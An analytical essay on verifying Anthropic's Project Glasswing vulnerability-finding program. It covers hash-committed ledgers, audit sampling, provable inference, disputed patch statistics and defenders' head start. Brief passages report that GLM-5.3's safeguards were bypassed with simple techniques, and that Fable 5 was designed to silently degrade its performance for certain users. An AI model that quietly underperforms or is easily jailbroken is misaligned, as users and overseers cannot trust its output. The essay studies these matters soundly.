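A reader can then download the record from the card, run SHA-3-512 on it with free software, and compare the result with the ledger entry. If the company had changed "low" to "high" in April to make the finding look more impressive, the two would differ. Security firms sometimes revise a rating for good reasons, and when that happens Anthropic's card shows the new rating, marked as revised, next to the sealed one.

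The last step may come later than expected. For flaws reported from January 2027, Anthropic may give a maintainer who is making progress 14 extra days, and it reserves the right to adjust deadlines in extenuating circumstances. It does not promise to show the report date while the window is open, so a reader may be unable to calculate when an entry should open. Someone who saves every update of the ledger can narrow this down by noting when the entry's status changed.

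### What a match proves

A match proves that the text on the card existed when the company published the fingerprint. The code version gives the earliest date the text could have been written, since nobody can describe a flaw in a version that doesn't exist yet. The fingerprint is only useful if the company publishes it before the flaw becomes public. On 27 March 2026, the day after FreeBSD's advisory, anyone could have described that flaw and published a fingerprint of the description.

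The date printed beside a fingerprint is weaker evidence than the fingerprint itself. "Date committed" comes from Anthropic's own records, and Anthropic warns that it can be earlier than the day the company computed or first listed the fingerprint. In May, Anthropic described the ledger as a way to prove a finding's "existence and commitment date". By November it claimed only that readers could check later details against the fingerprints, which is more accurate. Outsiders can rely only on the date when someone outside the company first saved the fingerprint. Anthropic also publishes a fingerprint of the whole dataset with each dated update, so anyone who saved the one from 2 November can tell whether a copy of that version produced later is genuine.

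A perfect match doesn't show whether Anthropic left other flaws out. The ledger is for findings it has reported or plans to report, and on 2 November it had 7,349 entries, about a fifth of the number of candidate flaws. A match also doesn't show that a flaw is real, because a record of a mistaken or invented flaw would match its fingerprint too. To find out whether anyone fixed the flaw, outsiders have to check the maintainer's own releases. Anthropic also lists no field for the model that found the flaw, so the opened records may not show whether a batch of findings from March came from Mythos Preview or from an older model. That information matters for checking promises tied to a capability jump.

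A company could also seal many findings and reveal only the good ones. Under its rules, Anthropic never removes a fingerprint from the ledger, which partly guards against this. It marks an entry "withdrawn" if, for example, it retracts the finding, learns that the flaw was already known, or edits the record (which creates a new fingerprint and a new entry), and "duplicate" if the flaw matches another of its own findings. If this happens before the reveal, the public sees only the label, the fingerprint and the commitment date, and can't tell whether Anthropic fixed a typo or made an embarrassing mistake.

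A finding withdrawn after the reveal normally keeps its full card, with the date and reason for the withdrawal. In some cases Anthropic takes back the reveal, leaving the fingerprint and identifiers up but withholding the text. It also leaves corrections visible, for example by crossing out a wrong advisory number instead of deleting it. Outsiders would benefit from tracking the share of entries that Anthropic closes without ever revealing them. If that share stays small, choosing which entries to reveal cannot have made the record look much better.

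### Clocks, witnesses and samples

An independent timestamp is the easiest way to make the dates trustworthy. The company sends the record's fingerprint to a timestamping service, which adds the current time and signs the two together. The service never sees the record itself, and the company can backdate an entry only with the service's help. Fingerprints can also be published in a newspaper. In 1995 a timestamping firm called Surety began printing a weekly fingerprint in the classified ads of the New York Times, where nobody could alter it afterwards.

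Timestamps do not stop a company from later deleting a ledger entry or showing different ledgers to different people. The web had this problem with certificates, the files a browser uses to check that it has reached the real site. In 2011, attackers broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate issuer, and made false certificates for Google's and other sites. Site owners had no list of issued certificates where they could have spotted the fakes. Google engineers then designed Certificate Transparency, a system in which issuers record certificates in public logs that can only be added to.

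Such a log hashes its entries in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, until a single fingerprint, the root, covers everything. A log the size of Anthropic's ledger takes 13 rounds of hashing, so 13 fingerprints are enough to prove that a given entry is included. A similar short proof shows that today's log contains all of yesterday's, unchanged. The operator signs the root, and outside witnesses compare the roots they receive, which exposes an operator who shows different logs to different people.

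Anthropic already has the rule against removal and the checksum for each update, but readers have to trust the company to follow the rule. A few universities or security firms could fix this by downloading each update, confirming that nothing had been removed, and signing the checksum. This would need little infrastructure, since all the fingerprints in the ledger take up less than half a megabyte.

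Witnesses still cannot tell whether the records are true. For that, somebody has to read some of them. An auditor bound to secrecy could pick sealed entries at random, obtain the records, check that the fingerprints match and try to reproduce the flaws. The chance that a sample of n entries includes at least one bad one is

1 − (1 − b)^n

where b is the share of bad entries in the ledger. If 5 percent are bad, 59 entries give a 95 percent chance of catching one. The choice has to come after the company has published its fingerprints, and by a method it cannot predict. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* proposes the same order for AI data centers, with commitments first and then random checks on machines cut off from any network.

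Maintainers could do some of this without an auditor. If Anthropic attached the sealed record to its report, a maintainer could confirm that the record matched the ledger months before the public could. An auditor who sampled the ledger would still miss flaws that the company never entered. To find those, the auditor would have to start from logs of the model's work and check whether a sample of its discoveries had been entered in the ledger, which requires much deeper access.

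### Proving which model answered

A defense-first release commitment usually concerns a particular model, and users cannot reliably tell from an answer which model wrote it. A defender who was promised the strongest model might be given a cheaper one. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) summarizes a May meeting on verifying AI development, held by the research group FAR.AI and the Center for AI Safety. It reports that proving which version of a model is running looked feasible and commercially useful, and that Anthropic had publicly committed to building a prototype. Anthropic published a prototype called FlashProve on 2 November, along with *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026).

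The developer first publishes a fingerprint of the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behavior. Each answer then comes with a zero-knowledge proof that those weights produced it. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) explains the general method, in which the prover treats the computation as an enormous set of equations and convinces the verifier that it knows intermediate values that satisfy all of them, without revealing those values. The prover has to encode its values in a way that spreads any single error widely, so the verifier can almost certainly catch an error with a modest number of spot checks in unpredictable places, instead of checking every equation.

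Anthropic tested FlashProve on Llama 4 Maverick, Meta's open model with 400 billion parameters. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* that committing to the weights took about 39 minutes, and that one commitment covers roughly 16 million requests. A single H100 graphics chip then proved about 110 tokens per second, or 1,000 tokens in nine seconds. An ordinary processor checked each proof in about 17 seconds. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* that the only earlier system to produce a proof for this model needed 14.3 hours per 1,000 tokens.

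Proving an answer still takes 70 to 95 times as much chip time as producing it. Sampling could help here as well, because FlashProve makes its proofs after the answers. A provider could be required to publish fingerprints of all its answers and then prove one in a thousand, chosen at random, which would add less than a tenth to its chip time. If it had secretly used another model for 1 percent of the answers, its chance of going undetected after 1,000 such proofs would be about one in 23,000.

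FlashProve cannot yet support a claim about a search for vulnerabilities. It is limited to 1,024 tokens per request, or about 750 words, according to Razzaq (2026) in *Anthropic Releases FlashProve*, and a model looking for flaws in a large program reads far more than that. Anthropic wrote machine-checked proofs of the protocol's security but, as Pogorelec notes, does not guarantee that the paper, the checked protocol and the running code all agree. Neither Anthropic nor any other lab planned to deploy the system, according to Сизов (2026) in *Anthropic працює над системою для підтвердження ідентичності моделей штучного інтелекту*. He also quotes the researchers' example of a developer who claims that an advanced cybersecurity model has checked a software library. A working version of FlashProve could link a finding to a model, which the ledger does not do.

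Other methods need less computation but more trust. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) favors secure hardware, in which a chip runs the model in a protected area and signs a statement about what it is running. This slows the model only modestly, but the user has to trust the chip's maker. *AViD Workshop 2026* adds that current versions protect poorly against physical attack and are usually impractical for the largest models. A checker could also rerun a sample of answers. But chips add numbers in varying order, which changes the rounding, so a rerun may not match the original exactly even if the company was honest.

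All these methods identify a model's weights more easily than the filters and hidden instructions around them, which matter a great deal for trusted access. Approved defenders often get lighter safeguards on a model that the public can also use. If both versions run on the same weights, a proof about those weights would not show which version someone got. Forethought's *Notes on Inference Integrity* discusses a related case. According to Anthropic's launch documentation for Fable 5, the model's performance would silently degrade if a filter detected that someone was using it to develop frontier language models. To show that defenders got the less restricted version, a company would also have to commit to its filters and hidden instructions and prove which of them it applied.

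### Completion dates and access lists

A fingerprint of the weights can prove that a model existed by a certain day, but it can't rule out that the model existed earlier. This is a problem for a promise that counts time from when a model is ready, because the company gains by making the model look newer than it is. It could finish the model in March, publish the fingerprint in May and count from May. It is also unclear which version should count as finished, because every snapshot has its own fingerprint and Anthropic has used even an early snapshot of Mythos Preview to look for flaws.

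A company could publish a fingerprint of its newest weights every week, whatever their state, so that it wouldn't be choosing the date itself. If a model released in June matched a fingerprint from March, everyone would know the model had existed in March. A proof of the training itself would be stronger because, if the company published commitments during training, it would also show when the work began. Peigné, Nguyen and Wang (2026) argue in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* that this can work even for the largest models. Current systems are far from that scale. One covered in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* handles only fine-tuning (a lighter adjustment of a finished model) on models of 3 to 13 billion parameters, and each step takes about a thousand times as long as it would without a proof.

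Hash commitments can also help with access lists. Each organization could sign a dated receipt when it gets the model, and the company could publish the receipts' hashes immediately and their contents later. An organization could find its own entry without learning who else was on the list, provided every receipt included a random number. Otherwise, a competitor could hash a standard receipt for every large bank until one matched. Receipts can't prove that nobody else had access, so checking a promise to offer a model to no other customer for 90 days means going through the company's account records.

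## What did outsiders find when they checked Project Glasswing?

At the April launch, Anthropic said Mythos Preview had taken a few weeks to find thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities (flaws unknown to the software's developers) in software including every major operating system and web browser. It described only a handful, so outsiders had to take the claim largely on trust. They have since been able to compare it with a public dashboard that Anthropic opened on 22 May, the CVE catalogue, and what maintainers write about the reports they receive.

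### From candidate to patch

The dashboard covers open-source software and leaves out what Glasswing's partners found in their own products. It starts from candidates, meaning every flaw a model suspects. Six outside security firms review some of these by reproducing the problem and judging whether it is real and how serious it is. Anthropic then reports the confirmed flaws to the software's maintainers, along with many candidates that no firm has reviewed.

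| Stage | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside firms | 1,900 | 6,376 |
| Confirmed by those firms | 1,726 (90.8%) | 6,009 (94.2%) |
| Reported to maintainers after review | 467 | 1,862 |
| Reported to maintainers without that review | 1,129 | 3,225 |
| All reports to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 1,451 | 3,635 |
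| Patched upstream | 97 | 629 |

The May column covers only what Mythos Preview had found. The November column also includes findings by Anthropic's other Claude models, going back to November 2025, so some of the growth may come from the wider count.

The share of reports that had been patched rose from 6.1 percent to 12.4 percent, but the share that maintainers responded to fell from 91 percent in May to 71 percent in November. In May the firms had confirmed 1,259 more findings than Anthropic had reported after review, and by November the difference was 4,147. Some of the unreported findings are duplicates or known bugs that need no report, but Anthropic says many are real bugs that it has lacked the capacity to report.

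The November figures also include a correction. Anthropic said three totals, including the total number of reports, were lower than on 2 October because it had stopped counting many reported findings that duplicated its other findings, along with some it had withdrawn. This made the count more accurate, and it also raised the fix rate by reducing the number of reports. If the roughly 1,670 duplicates in the November ledger had all stayed in the total, the rate would have been about 9 percent.

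### What the 94.2 percent covers

The "true positive rate" of 94.2 percent is the 6,009 confirmed findings divided by the 6,376 that the firms reviewed. The rate may not hold for the 31,590 candidates they had not reviewed, because Anthropic gives priority to findings that look critical or high-severity. Anthropic reported that by May the firms, and in a few cases its own staff, had assessed 1,752 candidates that Mythos Preview rated high or critical. Candidates with those ratings made up about nine-tenths of everything reviewed by then, but only 27 percent of all candidates. The reviewed sample is therefore weak evidence about the less serious candidates.

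The rate also does not cover the reports that maintainers received without the firms' review, which were about 63 percent of the total. Anthropic warns that these may contain false positives. In May, the dashboard's label for them included the words "at their request", meaning the maintainers' request. By November those words were gone, and Anthropic gave maintainers' requests as only one of the reasons for reporting directly.

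"True positive" is also a broad category. It includes duplicates and "won't fix" findings, which are real bugs that a maintainer is unlikely to repair, for example because the affected code is not normally reachable. Anthropic calls the true-positive rate only one proxy for impact and considers the number of patches more reliable. A true positive may also be less serious than the model rated it. Of the 1,752 candidates that Mythos Preview rated high or critical, reviewers judged 90.6 percent to be real, but only 62.4 percent to be both real and of high or critical severity.

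### An outside count

Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck has tracked the project since April. VulnCheck has a commercial interest in the subject, since it sells data on vulnerabilities and how attackers use them, and its posts end with an invitation to try the product. But Garrity keeps his list in a public repository, where anyone can check each entry.

VulnCheck explained in April that Garrity began by searching every CVE record for the word "Anthropic" and reading the 75 results. Of these, 35 concerned flaws in Anthropic's own tools or in other products that connect to them. The other 40 credited Anthropic or people working with it, including 28 for flaws in the Firefox browser. Only the FreeBSD flaw was publicly tied to Glasswing. Garrity later added GitHub's security advisories, commits (recorded code changes) to the Linux kernel, and Anthropic's ledger to his search.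 He also reads advisories by hand to catch flaws that the searches miss.

A CVE's credit to Anthropic does not identify which model found the flaw. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, published 22 of the 40 CVEs on 24 February. According to the flyingpenguin timeline, Mythos Preview became available inside Anthropic that same day, so an earlier model almost certainly found those 22. Garrity's count can also miss flaws, because the organizations that issue CVEs have no common rule for crediting finders.

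In June, Garrity counted 27 entries marked as fixed in Anthropic's ledger (*Observations on Anthropic’s Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger*), while the dashboard listed 97 patches and 88 advisories. The ledger omitted the FreeBSD flaw that Anthropic had featured at the launch, though the flaw appears in the November list. At the end of July, Garrity counted 126 published CVEs (*State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, 2026). In September, he found 202 fixed entries across 113 projects, while the dashboard listed 421 patches (*The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, 2026). By November his total had reached 442 CVEs, about 0.5 percent of all CVEs published that year, according to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026).

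That is nearly twice the 230 CVEs that Anthropic reports for its ledger. The counts differ partly because Garrity's list evidently includes work that Anthropic does not count under this program. The dashboard's public list in November includes 11 of the 40 CVEs on Garrity's April list. It omits the 28 Firefox flaws and one in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, although all 29 had been public for months.

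The 442 CVEs are good evidence that Anthropic and its collaborators find real flaws in important software. They do not show whether Mythos Preview had found "thousands" by April, because disclosure is slow and many of the CVEs are unrelated to that model.

Garrity also looks for signs that attackers have used these flaws, and by November he had found two cases out of 442. He takes this as a reason to doubt Anthropic's warnings about danger. But the low count is little evidence of what attackers could do if they had the model themselves. Attackers should have less chance to use a flaw that defenders find first and report privately, and exploitation often comes months or years after publication, as Garrity noted in July.

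### 0.6 percent or 12.4 percent?

VulnCheck's November post uses Anthropic's numbers to compare 217 ledger entries marked as fixed with 37,966 candidates, and calls the resulting 0.6 percent "a staggering failure". The dashboard's figures for the same date, also from Anthropic, are 629 patches and 5,087 reports, which gives 12.4 percent.

The numerators differ because Anthropic publishes two counts of repairs. The 629 are all the reported flaws that Anthropic knows maintainers have fixed, and the 217 are the ledger entries marked "fixed". Anthropic does not explain the gap. Garrity suspects that it prepared the ledger partly with AI and reviewed it too little. The reason may simply be timing. Anthropic names a project only after the disclosure window closes, and in September Garrity could count the projects behind all 202 fixed entries. The ledger therefore probably shows a fix only once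 Anthropic has opened the entry, whereas the dashboard counts it earlier. If so, outsiders can inspect the 217 repairs but have to take many of the others on trust. Timing would not explain why Garrity also found 70 CVEs in the ledger's CVE list and 82 in its main list.

The denominators differ even more. A candidate is only a suspected flaw, and Anthropic had not reported 32,879 of them to maintainers, who therefore had little chance to fix them. The 0.6 percent reflects false alarms and Anthropic's reporting backlog as well as slow repairs. The 12.4 percent leaves out the backlog, so a company could raise it by reporting fewer flaws.

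| Calculation | Result | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| 217 of 37,966 | 0.6% | Candidates that have led to a fix shown in the ledger |
| 217 of 7,349 | 3.0% | Ledger entries marked as fixed |
| 629 of 37,966 | 1.7% | Candidates that have led to any known fix |
| 629 of 5,087 | 12.4% | Reports that have led to any known fix |

The 12.4 percent figure is the right one for judging what happens after a maintainer gets a report. To judge how much of the models' findings has led to safer software, 1.7 percent is fairer than 0.6 percent because it includes every known repair. The trend also depends on which count is used. VulnCheck found only 15 more fixes in November than in September, while the dashboard's patch count rose by 208 between the figures used in the two posts.

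VulnCheck also misreads the ledger's duplicates. The "duplicate" label covers only repeats of Anthropic's own findings, but VulnCheck takes the increase it counted, from 2 in September to 1,670 in November (1,654 elsewhere in the post), as a sign that other people are finding the same flaws while Anthropic delays. The worry about delay is still reasonable, because in September Garrity found 18 cases in which the patch had come out before Anthropic reported the flaw.

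Several other recounts compare mismatched figures. In a June briefing for company boards, flyingpenguin (2026) compared 75 fixes with 23,019 vulnerabilities, but those fixes were for some of the 530 high- or critical-severity flaws that Anthropic had reported, so the comparable fix rate was 14 percent. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Claude Mythos found 10,000 critical vulnerabilities in one month* compared the 10,000 with 97 patches, but Glasswing's partners had found those 10,000 in their own software, and the patches were for open-source projects. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* (2026) used May figures in September and traced all 23,019 candidates to 281 projects. Anthropic had scanned more than 1,000 projects by May, and 281 was the number that had received reports.

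### Late updates and the 90-day report

In May, Anthropic said its dashboard would track progress over time. In late July, the ledger still had only its original 1,611 entries. Anthropic mentions later updates on 26 August, 2 October and 2 November, so the gaps between updates shrank from 96 days to 37 and then 31. On 21 November, the dashboard still showed the 2 November figures.

Some entries appear to have become overdue while the ledger went unchanged. In June, Garrity counted ten unrevealed findings past the 90-day window and 168 more that would reach it within a month. By late July, he put the number of overdue findings at more than 150. Anthropic's policy allows extensions and wider exceptions, which may cover some of these. But the ledger did not change for two months, so it seems more likely that Anthropic was not updating it.

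The period without updates included 6 July, the deadline for the public report that Anthropic had promised at the launch. VulnCheck had written in April that this report would be "the real tell", and on 8 June flyingpenguin advised boards to put off decisions that depended on Mythos's claimed abilities until the report came out. It is unclear whether Anthropic ever published a separate report. Garrity's posts of 28 July and 8 September examine Anthropic's disclosures in detail and mention none. This does not prove that there was no report, but he had been looking forward to it and would probably have used it.

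Anthropic may regard its May update as the report. The update came 45 days after the launch and included lessons learned, counts of repaired flaws and a description of new tools, which is nearly all the April wording required. But Anthropic titled the post "An initial update", promised "much more detail" once the patches were in wide use, and said it was still early in the 90-day disclosure windows. So Anthropic probably kept the promise as worded, but there is no sign that it gave the full account many readers expected in July. It could clarify this by saying which document it counts as the report.

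### What maintainers received

The maintainers of curl, a free program for transferring data over the internet, have published unusually detailed assessments of Anthropic's findings. The first batch, from Mythos Preview, contained five supposed vulnerabilities. The curl team confirmed one, judged another to be an ordinary bug and rejected the other three.

In late October, curl joined a new service that sends maintainers the models' reports without human review. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) explains that human checking had become the bottleneck, with about 6,000 of more than 29,000 candidates reviewed. Early on 5 November, curl received 45 claimed vulnerabilities in a single email. Stenberg (2026) reports in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that the maintainers confirmed five, all of low severity, and judged 36 to be "just a bug" and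 three not to be bugs. The remaining report had the problem backwards, and its suggested patch would have created the vulnerability it warned about.

Of those 45 reports, 11 percent identified a vulnerability and 91 percent identified a real problem of any kind. VulnCheck, using an earlier and partial count, took curl's rejections as a reason to doubt the firms' 94.2 percent rate. But no outside firm had reviewed these reports, and that rate includes real bugs that maintainers may choose not to fix. Stenberg thought the reports were high quality but "way too eager" to call bugs vulnerabilities. He also noted that curl had recently raised its standard for low-severity vulnerabilities.

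Other maintainers have been more positive. *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers* (Pogorelec, 2026) quotes Anton Arapov of the OpenSSL Corporation, who found Anthropic's reports as good as those from people and sometimes better, especially when they included a working demonstration of the attack. In a trial of an early version of the scanner, professional testers assessed 97 findings in 48 projects. Anthropic said 85 met its criteria for disclosure, 11 were real but duplicates, and one was invalid. The trial covered only findings rated high or critical, while Anthropic's analysis had rated 44 of curl's 45 findings as low. This may account for much of the difference.

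Maintainers tend to rate flaws as less serious than Claude does. Among the ledger entries that had both ratings in September, Claude had rated 91.5 percent high or critical, while maintainers had rated 51.3 percent that way. Anthropic says that maintainers often apply project-specific rules that Claude does not have when it rates a flaw. Outside firms agreed with Claude more often, giving the same rating to 88 percent of 1,868 findings. That comparison includes only findings that reached the ledger, so it leaves out those that reviewers rejected.

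Even good reports take time to handle. Before the May update, several maintainers told Anthropic that they were badly short of capacity, and some asked it to slow down. Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* (2026) acknowledges that reports are already overwhelming many projects, and recommends the service to those that can keep up with the serious ones. Unreviewed reports carry no mandatory 90-day deadline, which spares volunteers some pressure but also means outsiders may never learn what happened to those reports.

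### Schneier's complaint and Anthropic's reasons

The cryptographer Bruce Schneier criticized the May update in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (Schneier on Security, 2026). He complained that maintainers had patched almost none of the flaws, that there was "something fishy about the data", and that Anthropic was withholding details and asking people to trust it. A commenter repeated another blogger's question about why Anthropic did not attach a patch to each report. Many of the reports curl received did include one. Some of these patches needed almost no changes, but more often a maintainer had to work through an overlong report and write the fix.

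Anthropic had offered three reasons for the small number of patches. It was early in the 90-day window, maintainers sometimes fix flaws without announcing it, and the reports were adding work for maintainers who already had too much to do.

The November figures allow a rough test of the first reason. By then, every report sent before 22 May was more than five months old. Even if all 629 patches belonged to those 1,596 reports, only 39 percent of the reports would have led to a known fix. The share would be higher if Anthropic later removed many of the reports as duplicates. More reports were fixed with time, but most of the early ones probably still had no known fix long after 90 days. Anthropic estimated in May that a serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average, but that estimate could cover only flaws already patched, so it left out the slow cases.

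The second reason is plausible but hard to check, since Anthropic looks for unannounced patches by scanning code with Claude. The third has more support. After almost two weeks, curl still had eleven reported bugs to deal with, and maintainers across all projects were acknowledging a smaller share of reports. Anthropic also reported that companies had used Claude Opus 4.7, a model available to ordinary customers, to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. It said this was fast largely because the companies were fixing their own code.

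Schneier's complaint about secrecy applies less now than it did in June. The November dashboard lists the projects behind more than 90 CVEs, and readers can compare the opened records with the fingerprints in the ledger. But outsiders still know little about most of the 4,458 reported flaws without a known fix, and publishing the details would help attackers.

### What stayed out of sight

The least visible part of Glasswing is the work that partners did on their own software. Anthropic said they found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities in the first month, but it gave only examples. Cloudflare, whose network carries traffic for many websites, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox while testing Mythos Preview, the only example that ties a number of repairs to the model. Palo Alto Networks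 put out a release with more than five times as many patches as usual, but Anthropic did not say how many came from Mythos Preview.

A company that repairs its own servers may have no reason to publish anything, because its customers have nothing to install. The confidentiality terms that Anthropic loosened in May allow partners to share their findings but do not require them to.

Outsiders also do not know how much of the $100 million in credits the partners have used. Neither the May update nor the dashboard includes a figure. Each partner can presumably see its own use, but only Anthropic can add up the total.

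Anthropic has not published a list or count of the organizations it refused. A refused organization could say so publicly, but that would tell attackers that it lacks the model, and it may still hope to change Anthropic's mind.

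## Which measurements would show that defenders got ahead?

If Anthropic published everything still hidden about Glasswing, including how many credits the partners had used, outsiders would know how busy the defenders had been but not whether they had got ahead of attackers. People who evaluate public programs separate inputs, outputs and outcomes for this reason. Credits and seats (user accounts) are inputs, and reports and patches are outputs. The intended outcomes of a defense-first promise are machines that run repaired software and attacks that fail or never happen.

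### How each measure can mislead

Companies mostly announce their inputs because they control these almost completely and have little control over outcomes. But every measure can mislead, even when nobody intends it to.

| Measure | Who can observe it | How a company could game it | What would correct it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credits (input) | The developer; each recipient for its own share | Count offers as if recipients had used them | Publish credits used, and how the company prices them |
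| Seats (input) | The developer | Count accounts that nobody opens | Count accounts active in the past 30 days |
| Candidate flaws (output) | The developer | Scan more code and suspect more of it | Count only flaws that outsiders have confirmed |
| Reports (output) | The developer and maintainers | Send many trivial ones | Use the maintainers' own severity ratings |
| Share of reports patched (output) | Maintainers and the developer; partly the public | Report only flaws that are easy to fix | Publish the backlog of unreported flaws beside it |
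| Time to patch (output) | Maintainers and the developer; partly the public | Leave out flaws that nobody has patched | Follow every report from a given month, fixed or not |
| Patches installed (outcome) | Makers of self-updating software; for some servers, anyone who scans the internet | Choose programs that update themselves | Fix the list of programs in advance and include slow ones |
| Attacks (outcome) | Victims, security firms and governments | Count only attacks that victims report | Use the same public list every quarter |

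Average time to patch can look much too short when it leaves out flaws that are still unpatched. In May, Anthropic gave a two-week average for serious flaws, which excluded the 455 that were still unpatched. Well under half of all reports sent by then, serious or not, had a known fix by November, so the median time to a known fix was probably more than five months.

The most convenient public list for measuring attacks is the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue, which contains flaws that attackers are known to be using. It is kept by CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency. Anthropic's *Preparing your security program for AI-accelerated offense* advises security teams to patch everything on that list immediately and to rank other flaws by EPSS, a daily estimate of the chance that attackers will use a given CVE in the next 30 days. Because EPSS is a forecast, it can't show that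 a release commitment prevented any attacks.

### The net head start

The main question about a defense-first commitment is whether defenders had enough time. Their net head start is

L = (tG − tD) − r

where tD is the date defenders first get access, tG is the date the capability is open to everyone from any developer, and r is the time it takes to report a flaw, patch it and install the patch. If L is 10, users have the repair for a flaw found on the first day 10 days before attackers get the capability. If L is negative, attackers get it while people are still running the flawed version. Each day that passes before defenders find a flaw takes a day off its margin.

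Glasswing partners got access to Mythos Preview on 7 April, 63 days before the general release of Claude Fable 5 on 9 June. Anthropic's average of 14 days for a patch, plus about 45 days for users to install it, makes r 59 days. L is therefore 4 days, so fixes would have reached users in time only for flaws found in the first four days. Even that assumes that checking whether the flaws were real took no time. In practice, checking and reporting took much longer, and in May Anthropic still had 827 confirmed serious flaws in open-source software waiting to be reported.

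The 45 days are also a convention, not a measurement of how long users take to update. Anthropic used to wait that long after a patch before publishing full details, to give users time to install it. *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) gives a faster example. Windows Autopatch, Microsoft's managed update service, typically offers a patch to 90 percent of a customer's enrolled devices within seven days. The paper also notes that companies often take many weeks or months to fix a flaw.

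The table shows how L changes when one assumption changes at a time.

| Assumption | tD | tG | Gap in days | r | L |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 7 April | 9 June | 63 | 59 | 4 |
| Users install patches in 7 days | 7 April | 9 June | 63 | 21 | 42 |
| Users install patches in 90 days | 7 April | 9 June | 63 | 104 | −41 |
| Defenders' work began in February | 24 February | 9 June | 105 | 59 | 46 |
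| The defender joined Glasswing in June | 2 June or later | 9 June | 7 or less | 59 | −52 or less |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.5 sets tG | 7 April | End of April | 23 or less | 59 | −36 or less |
| Fable 5's safeguards hold, and the open-weight GLM-5.3 sets tG | 7 April | About 28 August | 143 | 59 | 84 |
| Fable 5's safeguards hold, and open-weight models take 6 to 7 months to catch up | 7 April | October or November | 183 to 214 | 59 | 124 to 155 |

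How far ahead defenders got depends on who counts as a defender. In February, Anthropic began scanning open-source software with an early snapshot of Mythos Preview, and flyingpenguin's timeline dates the model's availability inside the company to 24 February. Users of that software may have gained 42 days, but a bank that wanted to check its own code gained nothing until it had access. Most of the 150 organizations that joined in June, including power and water companies, had at most a week's head start over Fable 5. A single figure for all defenders hides these differences, and a company that wants a flattering one will count from the date its earliest partner got access.

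### When did everyone else catch up?

The end date is harder to settle because analysts must decide what a later model has to be able to do to count as equal. Finding a flaw and turning it into a working attack (an exploit) are different skills. *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) gives Mythos Preview's skill at building exploits as one of Anthropic's main reasons for restricting it.

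The evidence of a capability jump is also better for exploits. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen cybersecurity tests, most of them about building exploits, into one index. On that index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 3 to 13 months, and GPT-5.5 was two to three months ahead. Some early comparisons had rated the two models as equal, partly because they used a weaker early version of Mythos Preview and partly because both models scored near the maximum on several tests.

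Epoch AI was less sure about finding flaws. Across 21 large organizations, the number of high- and critical-severity CVEs was 142 percent above its 2025 level in April and 262 percent above it in May. But Glasswing also paid for a lot of searching, and older models with the same budget might have found many of the same flaws. According to AISLE, a security startup, some small open models also spot several of the flaws Anthropic used to showcase Mythos Preview. If spotting flaws is the capability that matters, tG may have come before April, in which case the defenders had no head start.

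Three models could set tG for building exploits. GPT-5.5 is the earliest, and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) lists its jump and Mythos Preview's, both in April, among the largest it has seen. But GPT-5.5 was clearly behind Mythos Preview on Epoch AI's index, so I don't think it should set the date. By late June, OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber was ahead of Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, on key tests, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026). But OpenAI gives its most capable security models only to approved users, so that model gave more defenders access without ending their head start. Fable 5 counts only if users can get round its safeguards. Even then, someone would have to decide how to treat the period when Anthropic paused it.

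That leaves open-weight models, which nobody can withdraw after release. The Chinese company Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai held back the weights for two weeks and gave selected security partners access in controlled environments. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* confirms that Z.ai then released the weights for anyone to use. This was a small defense-first release. Subtracting r, which was 59 days, from the partners' 14 days of early access gives a net head start of −45 days.

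Anthropic treats GLM-5.3 as the end of defenders' head start. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) write that Glasswing gave defenders time before attackers had similar models, and that "those models have now arrived". In their tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64 and 100 percent of the time but failed against Claude models with safeguards. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, which developed GLM-5.3, but Epoch AI also met no refusals from any provider in its own experiments with the model, described below.

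Whether GLM-5.3 matches Mythos Preview depends on the test. It scored 84.5 percent on CyberGym, a test of reproducing known flaws, and beat Fable 5. But Epoch AI suspects that leading models have nearly reached the highest score CyberGym allows, so its scores no longer separate them well. On a harder test, GLM-5.3 set a record for an openly available model but trailed the leaders. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that the security research firm Irregular saw it complete 3 of 13 multi-stage attack scenarios at least once.

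In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry places GLM-5.3 level with the best closed models of six to seven months earlier. Counting back from August gives January or February, before Mythos Preview. If the same lag applied to Mythos Preview, open-weight models would catch up with it in October or November, as in the last row of the table.

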